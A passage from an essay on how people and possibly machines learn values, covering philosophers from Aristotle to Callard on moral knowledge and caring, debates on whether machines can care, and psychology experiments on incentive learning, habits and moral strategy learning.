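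If the absurdity is only in the remark, it gives us no reason to think that moral knowledge includes caring. But some of the oddity remains when nobody mentions forgetting. *The Puzzle of Moral Memory* (2020) gives the example of someone memorising that capital punishment is wrong, as if for a vocabulary test. It tentatively explains the oddity by a connection between moral attitudes and character, which is close to Ryle's idea.

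Doyle tries to keep what is right in Ryle while admitting that people can forget moral truths. He imagines a shopper who reaches for a steak and suddenly remembers that eating meat is wrong. The shopper can't recall why he came to think so, and he has no feelings about it either way, but he trusts his memory and buys vegetables. Nobody would object if he had remembered a friend's birthday this way and bought a present, but something seems to be missing when he puts back the steak.

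The case resembles that of Eleanor, who took her friend's word that eating meat is wrong, but Doyle thinks it shows more. Eleanor could be accused of laziness, but the shopper may once have thought the question through carefully, so the fault can't lie in how he formed the belief. Doyle says that the shopper now believes a moral proposition without caring about it, and that we don't count this as full moral belief. In an analogy Doyle borrows, the Earth could exist without a star to orbit, but it would not then be a planet.

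One possible counterexample is a shopper who remembers that a company has a bad moral reputation but has forgotten why, and decides not to buy its products, which seems perfectly all right. Doyle answers that the shopper still cares about not supporting bad companies, and only relies on memory to know that this is one of them. If Doyle is right, a machine would not need a separate concern for every moral truth in its training data. A few general concerns would let it make good use of many remembered verdicts. Without any such concerns, it would be in the same position as the man with the steak.

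### Knowing to

Confucian philosophers reached a similar conclusion several centuries before Ryle. In *Is There Something More Than Knowing-how and Knowing-that?*, a post on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, Yong Huang discusses the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming. A son may know that he ought to love his parents and know how to do so, by keeping them warm in winter and cool in summer. Huang points out that the son could know both and still not love them.

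Such a son lacks what Wang called *liangzhi*, or good knowledge, which inclines the person who has it to act. Wang compared it to noticing a bad smell, where the disgust is part of smelling the odour and not a later decision. In the same way, someone with good knowledge wants what is right as soon as they see it, without looking for a further reason.

In the comments on the post, one reader suggested calling this "knowing to", as in "she knows to tell the truth". Another wondered whether that was just short for knowing that one ought to, and noted that "he knows to do that, but he won't" is ordinary English. Huang accepts that a person may not act on the knowledge, since she can have several inclinations at once and follow only one. A third reader worried that this makes wickedness look like ignorance, and Huang replied that on his account the wicked lack an inclination, not merely information.

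This view risks settling the matter by definition. If "knowledge" includes an inclination to act, then nobody can have it without being inclined to act. We would still have to find out how people acquire that inclination and whether anything other than a person can acquire it.

### Becoming just by doing just things

Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre. He saw that this sounds circular, because it seems that only a just person could do just things. He replied that a child can do the right thing by accident or because someone tells her to, just as she can write a correct sentence with a teacher guiding her. To act as a just person acts, she must also know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, and do so from a settled character.

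The practice is meant to change what she enjoys and what pains her, so that in time she feels uneasy hiding a broken cup and relieved when she owns up. The classicist Myles Burnyeat compared this to learning to ski. You can take other people's word that skiing is enjoyable, but you have to learn to ski to enjoy it yourself. Aristotle was therefore pessimistic about moral lectures. He thought that people can be moved by an argument only if their habits have prepared them for it, as a farmer prepares soil for seed.

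A habit in this sense involves much more than the automatic responses that psychologists call habits, or the drill that Ryle contrasted with training. Aristotle's honest person has to notice what each situation calls for. Ryle took a similar view of moral education. He asked why, if virtue can be taught, no college offers courses in industriousness, fair-mindedness or loyalty. Ars Docendi reports that he answered that people pass these qualities on by "inspiring, kindling, and infecting".

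McGrath would agree that upbringing matters, but for a different reason. She argues that a child who takes her first moral views from the people around her may have a good deal of moral knowledge before she can reflect on it. On that account, the adults contribute mainly by having correct moral views. Aristotle would say that they have also taught her to enjoy acting on what she knows.

This is close to the view that values grow out of reward, since approval and relief are rewards. But Aristotle also sets a standard for the result. If parents train their child to lie smoothly and enjoy it, she has gone through the same process, but he would say that she has learned badly.

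### Whether virtue is a skill

John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody could set down in rules what trained caring produces. However carefully someone drew up rules for acting well, she would eventually meet a case in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. For example, you might start with the rule that you should visit friends in hospital. One friend would hate anyone to see him in that state, so you add an exception. Another says that he would hate it too but is plainly hoping you will ignore him. You can go on adding clauses, but you need some sense of what would be kind to see which ones to add.

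McDowell supported this with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 reaches 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, and insists he is going on in the same way. More formulas won't help him, because he could misread those too. Even in arithmetic, people agree about the next step because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. Agreement about kindness depends on much more, including a shared sense of what is hurtful, what is funny and what matters.

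He also thought that a kind person does not usually weigh her friend's distress against the party she will miss. Once she has seen the distress, the party is no longer a reason to go, much as money is no reason for a believer to eat pork.

McDowell's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to program a machine with a moral code, but much less of a problem for machines that learn. Nobody has written down the rules for recognising sarcasm, but language models have learned to recognise it from an enormous number of examples. They may be able to learn to recognise kindness in the same way. A sceptic would have to rely on McDowell's other idea, that people see what kindness requires because they care about the things it protects.

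Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), disagrees with Ryle and holds that virtue is much like a practical skill. She means demanding skills, such as playing the piano well, rather than knacks like tying one's shoelaces. Learners begin by copying a teacher, but they have to understand what they are copying and then try to do it better. A trainee electrician who could only reproduce his teacher's wiring would be unable to wire a different house. Similarly, a boy who has seen his mother stand up to a bully has to work out what was brave about it before he can be brave in other situations.

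Annas's account fits much of what people say about growing up, but it has trouble with the fact that skills get rusty without practice. She could reply that honest people use their honesty every day, so it never gets rusty. But that is like saying people remember Christmas because they keep hearing about it, and it would again imply only that forgetting is rare.

Aristotle noticed another difference between skill and virtue. In a craft, it is better to make a mistake on purpose than by accident. A pianist who plays a wrong note as a joke is no worse a pianist for it, but someone who lies is less honest than someone who says something false by mistake. People can put a skill aside when they have other plans. Annas accepts that virtue, unlike skill, also involves a commitment to goodness. Her account is therefore partly encouraging for machines. They are good at acquiring skills through practice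 and correction, but the commitment would have to come from something else.

### Working towards a value

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) explains how adults can work to acquire values beyond those their parents gave them. In one of her examples, a student who is bored by classical music takes a course in it because she wants to learn to love it. She promises herself chocolate if she can stay awake until the end of the symphony.

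The student's reason for listening is hard to identify. If she only wanted a good grade, she would be content with passing the exam. She can't be listening for the sake of what music lovers hear in a symphony, because she doesn't hear it yet. Callard says that she has a "proleptic" reason, which she herself regards as a stand-in for the better reason she hopes to have later. This makes her different from someone who is merely ambitious, such as a man who sets out to get rich and already knows what he likes about money.

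Wentworth and Lorell would say that the student is finding out whether she valued music all along. On Callard's account, she is using the course to become someone who values music, rather than discovering a value she already had in September.

Aspiration needs a learner who sees her present grasp of a value as inadequate and wants to improve it. Parents and teachers can help, but they can't do this part for her. In most machine training, by contrast, a developer decides that an answer falls short and adjusts the model, which need not have any view of its own about the shortfall. A language model's statement that it hopes to become more honest would be a sign of aspiration only if the model also looked for its own failures and tried to correct them without being asked.

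### The case that machines do not care

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about understanding stories, such as one in which a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. When the farmer offers peace, the snake refuses because neither of them will ever forget what they lost. Haugeland thought that readers get the point because they have some idea of what losing a child or a limb would be like. He did not expect a computer to get it, because nothing is at stake for a computer.

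As a prediction about performance, this has not held up. Language models explain fables like this one quite well and can write new ones with the same moral. But Haugeland also complained that nothing matters to computers, and their success with fables doesn't show that anything does.

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio offered a reason for this in 2019. Living things have to keep their temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits, or they die. Man and Damasio think that feelings are how an animal experiences its success or failure at this, and that hunger and pain matter to it because they concern its own survival. An ordinary computer program has no condition of its own to maintain. Man and Damasio leave open the possibility that machines could feel, and suggest building robots out of soft materials that can tear, with sensors to detect the damage and a need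 to keep themselves in working order. If they are right, the obstacle is how engineers currently build machines.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks that a moral agent must be able to feel pleasure and pain. In her view, something that has never been hurt doesn't really understand what is bad about hurting others, and has no feelings of its own that would lead it to care about them. She concludes that we should hold people, not algorithms, responsible for what algorithms do.

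Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, ask whether machines can learn ethics as people do. They accept that a machine could if ethics were only following a code or imitating others, but they think it is more than that. A robot with a moral code would have to recognise which beings deserve respect, predict the results of its actions, and put a number on how good or bad each result is. A robot minding a child, for example, would have to combine the pleasure of a sweet with the child's health and education, using weights that someone had chosen more or less arbitrarily. They also object to machines that learn from examples, such as a driverless car trained on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which members of the public chose whom a driverless car should spare. They argue that such a car would only be copying the majority.

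Génova and colleagues suggest that virtue ethics has had little influence on machine ethics because it is hard to turn into rules or calculations, and they take this difficulty as a sign that it is the best account of human ethics. Older moral theories also judge people mainly by their intentions, so nobody has to trace the effects of an act into the distant future. To be judged this way, a robot would need intentions, and they think only a subject, someone who knows and directs himself, can have them.

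People face several of these difficulties too. They can't foresee the distant effects of what they do, and the paper concedes that the whole tradition of ethics has not reliably answered its questions about worth and consequences. The charge of copying the majority fits the driverless car better than it fits a language model whose developers have trained it on reasons as well as verdicts. Only the claim about subjects would rule machines out, and it needs an account of what a subject is that doesn't assume machines aren't subjects.

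### Feeling, caring and acting well

These writers could be claiming that machines cannot feel, that they cannot care, or that they cannot act well. Even in human beings, one of these can occur without another, though people often treat the three claims as the same. A man who cries at an advertisement about lost dogs and forgets it a minute later has felt something without caring much. A nurse at the end of a night shift may be too tired to feel anything for her patient but still go back to check his drip because she cares whether he recovers. A waiter who is bored and doesn't care about his customers can still serve them very well.

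Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, whatever the thing that has it is made of. On this view, to care about something is to have a stable pattern of attention, choice and correction. The nurse notices changes in her patient that a visitor would miss, gives up her break for him, and corrects her mistakes. Suppose the furniture shop's machine notices when a customer is about to misunderstand a delivery date, corrects her even though this loses the shop a sale, and goes back without prompting to fix a misleading message it sent the day before. If it does this with all sorts of customers, even under pressure from the sales manager, a functionalist would say that it cares about being honest with them.

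Critics can point out that a chess program keeps track of threats to its king, gives up other pieces to protect it, and changes its plan when the danger changes, but hardly anyone thinks that it cares about the king. Functionalists can fairly reply that the program's "concern" exists only inside one game and never competes with any goal outside it, whereas the nurse's concern for her patient competes with her hunger, her wish to go home and her fear of the ward sister. Caring may well be a matter of degree, and a chess program would have very little of it.

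An actor is a harder case because he may show every sign of loving the woman who plays his daughter, but only until the play ends. Language models can play many characters, so an honest manner in one conversation might also be a role. The functionalist therefore has to insist that the pattern be stable, so a few good conversations are very weak evidence of caring.

If the functionalist is right, machines can care, or at least the possibility cannot be ruled out just from what they are made of. Ryle's account leaves room for this reply, since he described caring as a habit of taking things seriously and did not tie it to any one feeling. But he thought it shows itself in shame, indignation and admiration. The woman in Scheffler's example worries when her marriage is going badly, and a machine that only watched for signs of trouble might lack part of what her caring involves.

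The reply does not address the claim that machines cannot feel. A machine could have the whole pattern without having any experiences, and Véliz would call it a zombie. Whether the machine has experiences matters a great deal for whether we could wrong it or blame it, but matters less to the customer asking when her sofa will arrive.

The functionalist reply also doesn't show that machines can act well, since a machine might care, in the functionalist's sense, about something bad, such as increasing the shop's sales no matter what harm that does. But the sceptics' arguments about feeling don't show that machines can't act well. Véliz's zombies behave just as moral agents do, so on her own description a machine without feelings could act impeccably.

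To argue that a lack of feeling would affect how a machine acts, a sceptic needs evidence that good judgement depends on feeling. Damasio offers some from a patient he called Elliot, who lost much of his capacity for emotion after surgery for a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could describe sensible ways of handling social situations, but he made one ruinous decision after another and lost his job, his savings and his marriage. His case suggests that people need feelings to choose well, even among options they understand. It is less clear that a machine would need them. Elliot lost much of the feeling he had learned to rely on when making decisions, whereas a machine that never had feelings would have had to learn some other way of choosing.

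## Whether people learn values as information, strategies or habits

Elliot had learned what mattered to him long before his operation. Philosophers disagree about what that kind of learning involves, and psychologists have tried to observe some of it in rats, mice and people.

Suppose the girl owns up about the broken cup, and her grandmother thanks her and makes no fuss. She may have gained a piece of information, that her grandmother minds lies more than breakages. If so, hearing that her grandmother has since become furious about breakages should be enough to make her think again at once. Or the relief may have strengthened a habit of owning up. The habit would then continue for a while after it had stopped doing any good, and only repeated bad experiences would weaken it. Or she may have learned a strategy, a general way of making decisions, such as keeping to the rules when she is unsure.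 In that case the good outcome should also affect choices unrelated to cups or honesty, such as whether to pick a neighbour's apples.

### Sugar water for a thirsty rat

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied how animals learn what a reward is worth. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes the basic experiment. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and to pull a chain. One action earned food pellets and the other earned sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The sugar water would now relieve their thirst, and the rats already knew which action produced it, but they worked harder for it only if the experimenters had first let them drink some while thirsty.

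Psychologists call this *incentive learning*, which means learning how much an outcome is worth by experiencing it in the relevant bodily state. The same happens with other changes of state. Rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry slow down only after they have eaten that food while full, and rats that learned while full speed up only after they have eaten it while hungry. Even the connection between hunger and food seems to take some experience, since rat pups that had never eaten while short of food did not look for it when they were hungry.

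Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, tested whether mice learned from the taste of sugar water or from their surroundings. The mice were first trained to press a lever for sugar water when they had gone only two hours without food. The researchers then withheld food from all of them for 16 hours. While the mice were hungrier, some drank sugar water and others did not, and some went back into the training box while others did not. The next day the researchers counted lever presses for five minutes, during which pressing produced nothing. Mice that had drunk sugar water while very hungry pressed more, wherever they had drunk it. Being in the box without drinking made no difference.

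That effect was modest, but the reverse experiment produced a clearer one. Seven mice trained while very hungry, then drank sugar water when they were no longer very hungry. The next day, they pressed much less than eight mice that had stayed hungry throughout.

Baltz and colleagues also reduced activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while mice were drinking. The hungrier mice still licked as if the drink had become tastier, but they did not later work harder for it. So a mouse can enjoy something more than before without learning that it is worth more effort.

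Incentive learning looks like gaining an unusual kind of information, because the rat apparently has to taste the drink to get it. Burnyeat similarly remarked that you have to learn to ski before you can enjoy skiing. The rats' behaviour fits two descriptions. Wentworth and Lorell could say that the rat is finding out how much it values sugar water when thirsty, while someone who thinks that reward creates values could say that the drink gave sugar water a worth it did not have before.

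### A lever that meant salt

Rats sometimes want a reward more in a new state before they have tasted it in that state. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports an experiment that showed this. Twelve rats learned that when a metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, brine would soon flow into their mouths through a tube. The brine was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third lever signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

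The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt, a condition these rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever appeared again, without brine, and the rats went straight to it the first time it appeared. They sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they went on ignoring the third lever. They did not taste the brine until later that day, and then they licked their lips and paws as rats do with something sweet. Once their salt levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

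Earlier work supports the same conclusion. According to Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, rats short of salt have sought out a bitter or sour liquid that experimenters had once mixed with salt. They drank it even though it no longer contained salt and they had never tasted salt while short of it.

A learner that only stored the results of past experience could not do this. Every earlier appearance of the lever had ended in disgust, so its stored worth should have stayed low until the rat tasted brine again and liked it. Zhang and colleagues proposed a formula in which the body's present state changes the stored worth on the spot. Leaving out anything the cue predicts for later, it is:

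pull of the cue = r + log κ

Here r is the worth the animal has learned, and κ (kappa) reflects its present state. When the state is the same as during training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pull equals the learned worth. Suppose r is −1 for the salt lever. If a shortage of salt raises κ to 20, then log κ is about 3 and the pull becomes about +2, with no new learning. The formula describes the reversal, but it needs the added assumption that this κ applies only to salt. Otherwise the sugar lever would have become more attractive too. So the rats must have remembered that the lever meant *salt*, as well as that it meant something nasty.

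### How both results can be true

In the salt experiment, the rat did not have to do anything to get the brine, and the lever was only a signal. In the sugar-water experiment, the rat had to choose an action for the sake of what it produced. Burton and Balleine argue that different systems control the two kinds of behaviour. A cue's pull depends directly on hunger, thirst and other bodily states, so it changes as soon as they do. When an animal pursues a goal, it relies on an estimate of how good the outcome is, which it revises by consuming the outcome. A man who is short of salt for the first time might find a dish of olives on the table hard to ignore, yet not think of going out to buy any.

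*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea about cues to the psychologist Frederick Toates. Researchers already knew that hunger makes food taste better and that being cold makes warmth feel better. In the 1980s, Toates suggested that these states also make cues for food and warmth more attractive.

The division is not always clear. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that rats short of salt have usually failed to work for it until they tasted it again, but they also cite an experiment in which such rats immediately pressed more on a lever that had given them salt. They explain that a lever paired with salt is a signal for salt as well as a means of getting it, so the rats could have pressed it because the signal attracted them. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nearly every means of getting something is also a signal for it.

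The salt rats had learned information, that the lever predicted a salty taste, and their bodies supplied the desire for salt. If all values worked this way, teaching people facts would be enough to give them new values, provided they already had the right need. But while the body has evolved to detect a shortage of salt, nobody has found a comparable detector for a shortage of honesty. Byrnes and Heyes disagree about whether people are born with social drives that could play this role.

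### Testing for a habit

Psychologists test whether a behavior is a habit by making its result worthless. In an *outcome devaluation* test, an animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing, either by letting the animal eat as much of it as it wants or by giving the animal a drug that makes it feel sick after eating it. The animal then gets the lever back, but the lever no longer delivers anything, so the animal can't learn anything new from pressing. An animal that presses for the sake of the food should now press less. If it presses as much as before, the lever triggers the pressing directly, which is called a habit. Long training makes habits more likely.

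Incentive learning complicates the test. A rat that hasn't tasted the food since becoming full or ill may keep pressing because it hasn't learned that it now likes the food less. Experimenters therefore have to make sure the rat has tasted the food in that state before concluding that it is acting from habit.

The test has also proved difficult to use on people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in volunteers by training them for longer. People have habits, but a few days of pressing buttons in a laboratory may not be enough to create one.

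The nearest moral equivalent is an act that is normally harmful but harmless on this occasion. Many people dislike pointing a fake gun at someone and pulling the trigger, even when they know that it can't fire. Since the usual reason for the dislike is missing, the dislike seems to be tied to the act itself, as a habit would be. However, people may also dislike what the act represents, just as many would hesitate to stick pins in a photograph of their mother.

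### Learning not to hurt a stranger

Many researchers now study habits using a distinction from machine learning. *Model-based* learning means learning what actions lead to, then choosing based on what those outcomes are worth now. *Model-free* learning means storing an estimate of each action's worth, based on its past results, without representing what the action leads to. After hearing that a bridge has closed, a model-based commuter can plan another way home, while a model-free commuter has to try the routes and learn from the results.

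Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, compared how people learn to spare themselves pain and how they learn to spare a stranger. They analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people. In each round, the participant chose one of two pictures, which led to one of two coloured zones. Each picture led to its usual zone about 70% of the time and to the other zone otherwise. In the zone, the participant chose between two more pictures, and the result was either a moderately painful electric shock or no shock. The chance of a shock from each of these pictures drifted, so participants had to keep learning. In some blocks the shocks were for the participant, and in others they were for a stranger who was also taking part. At the end, each received a tenth of the shocks they had accumulated.

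The two ways of learning lead to different choices after a rare route. Suppose a woman picks a picture that usually leads to the blue zone, but this time she lands in the yellow zone and causes a shock. A model-free learner blames the picture for the shock and switches. A model-based learner concludes that yellow is dangerous and picks the same picture again, because it usually leads to blue.

| Route this time | Result | Next choice if model-free | Next choice if model-based |
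|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Shock | Switch | Switch |
| Usual | No shock | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare | Shock | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare | No shock | Repeat | Switch |

People combined model-free and model-based learning. Lockwood and colleagues summarised the mixture with a weight that is 0 for a purely model-free learner and 1 for a purely model-based one. It averaged 0.55 when the shocks were for the participants themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. The difference arose mainly because people were more likely to switch away from the picture they had chosen after a shock to the stranger than after a shock to themselves, even when a rare route had led to the shock.

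One explanation is that people have a quick, automatic tendency to avoid whatever has just hurt someone, which would be useful in social life. Another is that planning takes effort and people make less effort for strangers. But participants responded equally fast in both conditions and rated the stranger's shocks as just as unpleasant as their own. They also treated the two conditions alike when nobody got a shock, although people making less effort for strangers should have been less careful then too. Careful planning would not have prevented any shocks in this task. Even so, Lockwood and colleagues do not rule out the effort explanation, or the possibility that people used a more complicated model of the task that only looked model-free.

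People who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several also tended to rely more on model-free learning on the stranger's behalf (a correlation of 0.37). This fits the theory that a firm rule against harm comes from model-free learning, but with 36 participants the correlation is very uncertain. Another result fits less well, because the theory links model-free learning to how unpleasant an action feels to perform. In this study, several signs of model-free learning were associated instead with judging actions by how much suffering they cause.

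These results do not show that people learn morality as a habit. The participants changed course after a single shock, whereas a person with a habit keeps doing something after it has stopped being worth doing. They also already cared about not hurting strangers when they arrived, or at least behaved as if they did, and learned in the scanner which pictures to avoid.

### Learning how to decide

Testing whether people learn strategies requires a different kind of experiment, in which the right action keeps changing while the better way of choosing stays the same. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) designed such a test for *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* and ran it in four experiments with 2,328 people. Each participant read 13 moral dilemmas loosely based on real events. In each, a moral rule favoured one option and a simple count of costs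 and benefits favoured the other.

One dilemma takes place on a sinking ferry in 1987. A man has frozen halfway up a rope ladder and is blocking everyone below him. If you push him off, he will probably die and the others will be able to climb out, but if you leave him there, many of them will probably drown. After choosing, participants read what happened next. For a randomly chosen half, cost-benefit choices always turned out well, so pushing the man saved the passengers. For the other half, following the rule always turned out well. If they left the man alone, he soon lost his grip and fell, and the others escaped. If they pushed him, he brought the ladder down with him and everybody drowned.

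Participants could not do well just by learning to act or to hold back, because the proposed action was the cost-benefit option in eight dilemmas and what the rule required in five. One of those five actions was resigning from a laboratory that experiments on animals.

| Which choices turned out well (first experiment, 387 people) | Cost-benefit choices in the first dilemma | Cost-benefit choices in the last dilemma |
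|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit choices | 51.8% | 68.2% |
| Rule-following choices | 55.7% | 44.3% |

A dozen short stories changed many people's choices, in whichever direction the stories favoured. People's judgements of how morally right each action was changed less, and in the second experiment the researchers detected no change. Nearly a third of the people who saw cost-benefit reasoning succeed every time still followed the rule in the last dilemma.

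Maier and colleagues described two ways a person might learn a strategy. In the model-free version, each strategy has a single value, which the person moves towards their rating of the latest outcome, on a scale from −1 (extremely bad) to 1 (extremely good). For example, if someone values cost-benefit reasoning at 0.5, has a learning rate of 0.2, and rates the outcome of using it 0 (neutral), the value falls to 0.4.

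- She expected 0.5 and got 0, so her estimate was too high by 0.5.
- The new value is 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4.

If she had rated the outcome −1, the value would have fallen to 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.2. Another formula converts these values into the probability of choosing each strategy. This example assumes that rule-following is still worth 0.5 to her and that she is fairly sensitive to differences in value (a setting of 5 in the formula). Her chance of using cost-benefit reasoning then falls from 50% to about 38% if its value drops to 0.4, and to about 18% if it drops to 0.2.

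In the model-based version, the person estimates how likely each strategy is to produce a good outcome. She starts as if she had already seen equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. With a flat prior, she starts with one of each, so she gives cost-benefit reasoning a 1/2 chance of turning out well. After one bad outcome, she has one good and two bad, and the chance falls to 1/3. If she had started with five of each, the same bad outcome would have lowered it only to 5/11, or about 45%. Her estimate depends only on whether each outcome was good or bad, so a disaster lowers it by the same amount as a mild disappointment.

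Maier and colleagues fitted these models to each person's choices, along with models of people who learned only whether to act or hold back and people who did not learn at all. When cost-benefit choices succeeded, strategy learning best explained the choices of 86 to 93% of participants in the three experiments where they made this comparison. When rules succeeded, it best explained the choices of only 28 to 42%, and most of the others seemed to learn only whether to act or hold back. The researchers suggest that this is because there are many rules but only one way of counting costs and benefits. For example, someone who learns that telling the truth leads to good results does not thereby learn the same about following the rule against killing.

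The model-based version fitted far more strategy learners than the model-free one. In the second experiment, participants also rated good outcomes as more likely for the kind of choice that had been succeeding. But both groups felt about equally bad when they imagined firing a prop gun at an actor. Thirteen outcomes had changed what people expected to work without noticeably changing this aversion. The researchers warn that the likelihood ratings could be rationalisations, since someone who has come to dislike an option may say it will probably end badly.

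### Whether the lesson lasted

After the dilemmas in the first experiment, people who had seen cost-benefit choices succeed agreed more with statements endorsing harm to a few for the sake of many. The difference was moderate, a little over half a standard deviation. Psychologists usually treat a person's answers to such questionnaires as stable.

In the second experiment, participants also divided £200 between a charity that promotes human challenge trials, in which researchers infect healthy volunteers to speed up work on vaccines, and one that funds conventional medical research. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision. Those who had seen cost-benefit choices succeed gave an average of £97.70 to the first charity, and those who had seen rules succeed gave £86.73. This is weak evidence of an effect, because the difference only just reached statistical significance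 in a one-sided test. The third experiment had more than twice as many people and three pairs of charities. There was no clear effect on donations across all participants, but there was a clear one among those whose choices showed evidence of strategy learning.

In the fourth experiment, the attitude questions and donations came about two hours later on average, in what looked like an unrelated study by researchers at another university. The strategy learners again showed the effect, so they were probably not just trying to please the experimenters.

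However, a comparison among strategy learners is less secure than one between whole groups assigned at random. People counted as "learners" based on how they responded to the outcomes, and someone who already favoured cost-benefit reasoning may be more likely to look like a learner when that reasoning succeeds. Comparing the learning models with models of fixed preferences reduces this problem but may not remove it. The change in attitudes in the first experiment does not have this problem, because it appeared across all participants.

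Maier and colleagues estimate that at most 5% of people stick to moral rules whatever the consequences. That seems too strong, since a woman who breaks a rule in a case about stolen tax records may still refuse to push anybody off a ladder. More interestingly, they suggest that some people insist on rules because breaking them has gone badly for them. Two people could then disagree fiercely about lying while both caring about how the people around them fare. Their disagreement would be about strategy, and each could learn from the other's experience. But the participants could learn from the outcomes only because they already thought it bad for passengers to drown.

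### Learning a rule from examples

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that people also acquire moral rules by a kind of statistical reasoning. His book *Rational Rules* (2021) draws on experiments in which adults read about people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged whether further cases broke it too. When every example showed somebody doing something, such as putting a toy on a shelf, participants mostly took the rule to forbid only such actions. When some examples showed people leaving a toy where they had found it, participants took the rule to forbid allowing the same result as well.

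A small calculation shows that this reasoning is sensible. Suppose a narrow rule forbids four ways of putting toys on the shelf, and a wide rule forbids those four plus four ways of leaving toys there. A learner sees three offences, each drawn at random from those the rule forbids, and all three involve putting toys on the shelf. The chance of drawing each offence she saw is 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the wide rule. For all three, the chances are 1/64 and 1/512, so what she saw is eight times as likely under the narrow rule. If she began by thinking the two rules equally likely, she should now be about 89% confident in the narrow one.

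Nichols uses this to explain why most people think it worse to kill someone than to let someone die. Adults mostly scold small children for things they have done, such as hitting a brother, and seldom for harm they failed to prevent. A child who reasons well from these examples will conclude that the rules are mainly about actions. She would not need to be born with the distinction or be taught it explicitly.

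This is the best evidence that people can learn part of morality as information. It also fits the puzzling result of the ferry experiment, where many of those who saw rules succeed did not become more attached to rules in general. But people can learn about a value without adopting it. The participants could work out what the shelf rule forbade without caring where anyone put the toys.

### Values over a lifetime

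In all these experiments, the learner already cared about something. The rats and mice liked sugar, Lockwood's volunteers wanted to avoid shocks, and Maier's volunteers thought that saving lives was good. Such experiments can show how a learner connects an existing concern with a new lever, picture or way of deciding, but not how the concern began.

Food also differs from most of what people value. It satisfies a need that comes and goes within hours, and a rat can find out how good it is in one mouthful. Someone may value her marriage or her religion through years when it brings little pleasure, partly because of her history with it. Invented dilemmas are closer to moral life, but the deaths in them are imaginary, participants see the results immediately, and they don't have to face a bereaved family. In the fourth ferry experiment, the longest gap between the lesson and the later test was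 about nine hours.

Twin studies estimate how much genes contribute to differences in people's values. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins have more similar values than fraternal twins do, and both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. Suppose that scores for benevolence correlate at 0.4 between identical twins and at 0.2 between fraternal twins. The standard estimate doubles the difference, which attributes 40% of the variation between people to genes. Because that accounts for all of the similarity between identical twins, the estimate attributes none of the variation to the home they shared. It attributes the other 60% to experiences that the twins did not share and to measurement error.

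In *Beyond Culture and the Family* (2020), Louise Twito and Ariel Knafo-Noam reviewed twin studies of values. They found that genes accounted for a moderate share of the differences between people, experiences particular to each twin accounted for much of the rest, and the home twins share usually accounted for little.

Twin studies explain only *differences* between the people in them, so this does not rule out the view, held by Aristotle and others, that upbringing forms people's values. Nearly all twins in Japan speak Japanese, and a twin study confined to Japan could not detect that they learned it from the people around them. If nearly every family in a country teaches its children that cruelty is bad, a twin study there will not detect the effect of that teaching either. Parents may also treat two children differently, or the same scolding may shame one twin and amuse the other, and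 researchers would count either effect as unshared experience. Genes might also work through learning, as Turner suggested.

Around 1970 Milton Rokeach, whose survey Schwartz later built on, tested whether teaching changes values. He showed American students how their fellow students had ranked various values, pointed out that they had put freedom far above equality, and suggested that they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. More than a year after receiving these few minutes of information, the students still ranked equality higher than they had before. They were also more likely than a comparison group to respond when a civil rights organisation invited them to join. Rokeach thought the information worked by making students dissatisfied with themselves, which would mean that they already wanted to be fair-minded.

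Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv (2014) tried to make people more benevolent in three experiments with 142 students in all. Some students did exercises that encouraged them to persuade themselves that helping others is important, while a comparison group did similar exercises about being flexible. The first group came to rate benevolence as more important. In one experiment they were also more willing to volunteer, and in another the change in their ratings lasted at least four weeks. The students could probably guess what the exercises were for, and four weeks is short compared with how long people can hold a value. Most people also rate benevolence highly, so the exercises may have strengthened a concern the students already had.

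## Whether a machine that knows human values also acts on them

Arieli's students probably had some concern for other people to build on, but a language model might have none. It can learn what people value in great detail from text. AI researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether that knowledge would affect what a capable machine does.

### A genie that understands the wish

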